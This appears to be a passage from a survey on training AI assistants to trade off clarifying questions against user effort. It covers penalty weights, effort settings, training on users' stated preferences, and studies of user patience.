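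These results concern agents working alone with software. Nobody had to answer their questions, and each agent managed a fixed budget of a single resource. An assistant might have to manage separate limits on questions and tokens, and a user might add a time limit halfway through the task.

### Weights as an input, and effort settings

The designer can give the assistant a penalty weight instead of a budget, as Ultes et al. and Berant et al. did in the experiments described in the previous section.

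*One Model for All* (2026) argues that standard training commits a model to one average preference chosen by its developer, so the model can't easily adapt when a user cares more about, say, conciseness than helpfulness. Training a separate model for each weight would solve this, but according to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), separate policies have to learn similar behavior twice, which a shared policy avoids. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less training, in which developers train one model per objective and then average the models' parameters, or their next-token probabilities, in proportion to the user's weights. The drawback for efficiency is that a model trained only to be brief would learn to do nothing.

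A shared policy is usually trained to maximize its average reward over all the weights. As with Ana and Ben's shared budget, good results at common weights can hide poor ones at rare weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) notes that a shared policy also still has the limits of a weighted sum, so no setting would produce policy B in the three-policy example.

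Group normalization also makes a weight stated in the prompt less effective. When every attempt in a group succeeds, normalization cancels the weight, so the group trains the assistant to be equally brief whatever weight the prompt contains. Stating a budget and penalizing only overruns helps, because the budget determines which attempts lose reward.

Some products already have an effort setting, and Lamb and colleagues write that current agents give users some control over tokens, tool calls or actions. They report that the developers of Kimi K3, a 2026 language model, trained a separate expert model for each effort level, with a reward that drops sharply when the model exceeds its budget, and then trained a single model to imitate the experts. This is close to training one policy per penalty weight and then deploying a single policy with an adjustable setting. However, limiting tokens or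 tool calls doesn't limit how many questions the user has to answer, and a low-effort assistant that stops looking things up might ask the user more questions.

### Training on stated preferences

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, let simulated users state how they want to be asked. Their agent, a 36-billion-parameter model, worked on two kinds of vague request: finding the functions in a program that need changing, and answering research questions by searching documents. They trained it on 12 preferences and held back eight for testing. Each preference has its own penalty:

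| Stated preference | Penalty |
|---|---|
| No questions | 1 if the agent asks any |
| Questions only at the beginning | 1 if the agent asks later |
| At least three questions | 1 for each question short of three |
| One question at a time | 0.5 for each violation |
| Short questions | 0.1 for each violation |

A first question therefore lowers the reward with some users and raises it with others, so no single weight could suit both. It cancels the whole reward for a solved task when the user wants no questions, but avoids a penalty of the same size when the user wants at least three.

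The reward also depends on how hard a question is to answer. There is no penalty for a question that the user can answer from the full task description. The penalty is 0.1 for a question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for one that would require the user to read code or documentation. These penalties are closer to the user's real effort than a count of turns, although they rely on the simulated user, GPT-5-Nano, to classify each question.

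The scores below are out of 100.

| Training | Task score, code | Preference score, code | Task score, research | Preference score, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 64.8 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 48.2 |
| Success and question effort | 55.5 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 55.5 |
| Success, effort and preferences | 56.3 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 76.9 |

Training on success alone made the agent worse at following preferences. Adding the preference reward reversed this. At least for these preferences, the agent could serve users differently with almost no loss of task success.

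The preference score covers only conversations in which the agent asked something, so an agent gets no credit for correctly asking nothing when the user wants no questions. The trained agent asked a question on 100% of vague coding requests, up from 50%. If some of those requests came from users who wanted no questions, the agent ignored their preference despite the large penalty.

The agent also adapted to the eight preferences it hadn't seen in training. These concerned the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian, in capital letters or with a joke, and none limited how many questions the agent could ask or when. The result shows that the agent can follow new instructions about style, which is much easier than respecting a new limit on effort.

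Participants in a study of 33 programmers said the trained agent had followed their preferences in 68% of sessions, a higher share than for GPT-5 or the untrained model. Some still complained that it asked too many questions or asked them in the wrong format.

### Patience depends on the conversation

A user's patience may vary with the assistant, rather than being a fixed quantity the assistant can look up. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people recreate pictures with both a trained and an untrained assistant. Each assistant asked questions until the person chose to stop, up to a maximum of 15. People answered an average of 4.9 questions per picture from the untrained assistant and 2.8 from the trained one, and got better pictures with the trained one.

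Since the same people took part in both conditions, the difference must come from the assistants. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, so people may have tired of them sooner. But the average round with the trained assistant was also shorter, at 440 seconds against 534. A designer who set a limit of five questions based on people's patience with the untrained assistant would have allowed nearly twice as many as people wanted from the trained one.

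They had also trained a version with simulated users who stopped answering at a random point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient simulated users and one question allowed per hidden detail, this version recovered 65.9% of the missing details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. The assistant wasn't told how patient each user was, so it could only learn one order of questions for everyone. Asking the most useful question first is also good for patient users, which may be why the extra training didn't help.

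### The case for one weight

A single weight is simpler to train and check, and it doesn't require the assistant to guess anything about its users. Whether it treats them equally is less clear. In the example with Ana and Ben, the same weight gives them very different numbers of turns, and equalizing the turns would require very different weights. An operator who wants equal treatment therefore has to decide what to equalize, such as the weight or the number of turns.

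Differences in the value of users' time don't justify separate weights by themselves either, because they change the cost of a turn and the cost of a failure in the same proportion. Suppose a turn takes 40 seconds and a failure leaves the user to do the task by hand, which takes 40 minutes. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, a turn costs $0.33 and a failure $20. At $60 an hour both figures double, so their ratio, the penalty per turn, stays at 0.017. The weight should differ only if a failure has consequences other than lost time, or if some users take longer over each turn. For example, an expert may answer in ten seconds a question that a beginner spends half an hour looking up.

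Guessing a user's type has to be quite accurate to be worthwhile. Suppose that 80% of users are patient, with a true penalty of 0.02 per turn, and the rest are hurried, with a penalty of 0.08. Policy C from the earlier example is best for the patient users and policy A for the hurried ones, and giving either group the wrong policy loses 0.18 per conversation. Using C for everyone loses an average of 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036. An assistant that guesses each user's type, for example from how tersely they write, does better only if it is right more than 80% of the time. A wrong guess is also unfair in a way that a uniform policy isn't, because a patient user who writes short messages gets worse answers without knowing why.

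If users state a limit, the assistant doesn't have to guess it. The experiments with stated budgets suggest that one model can respond to such limits without performing much worse when the limit is generous. However, users often don't know how many questions a task needs. Someone who asks for no questions may not realize that the request is too vague to answer. The assistant could give a first answer and add that two details would improve it. The user can then decide whether to provide them, and no extra turn is needed if the answer is good enough.
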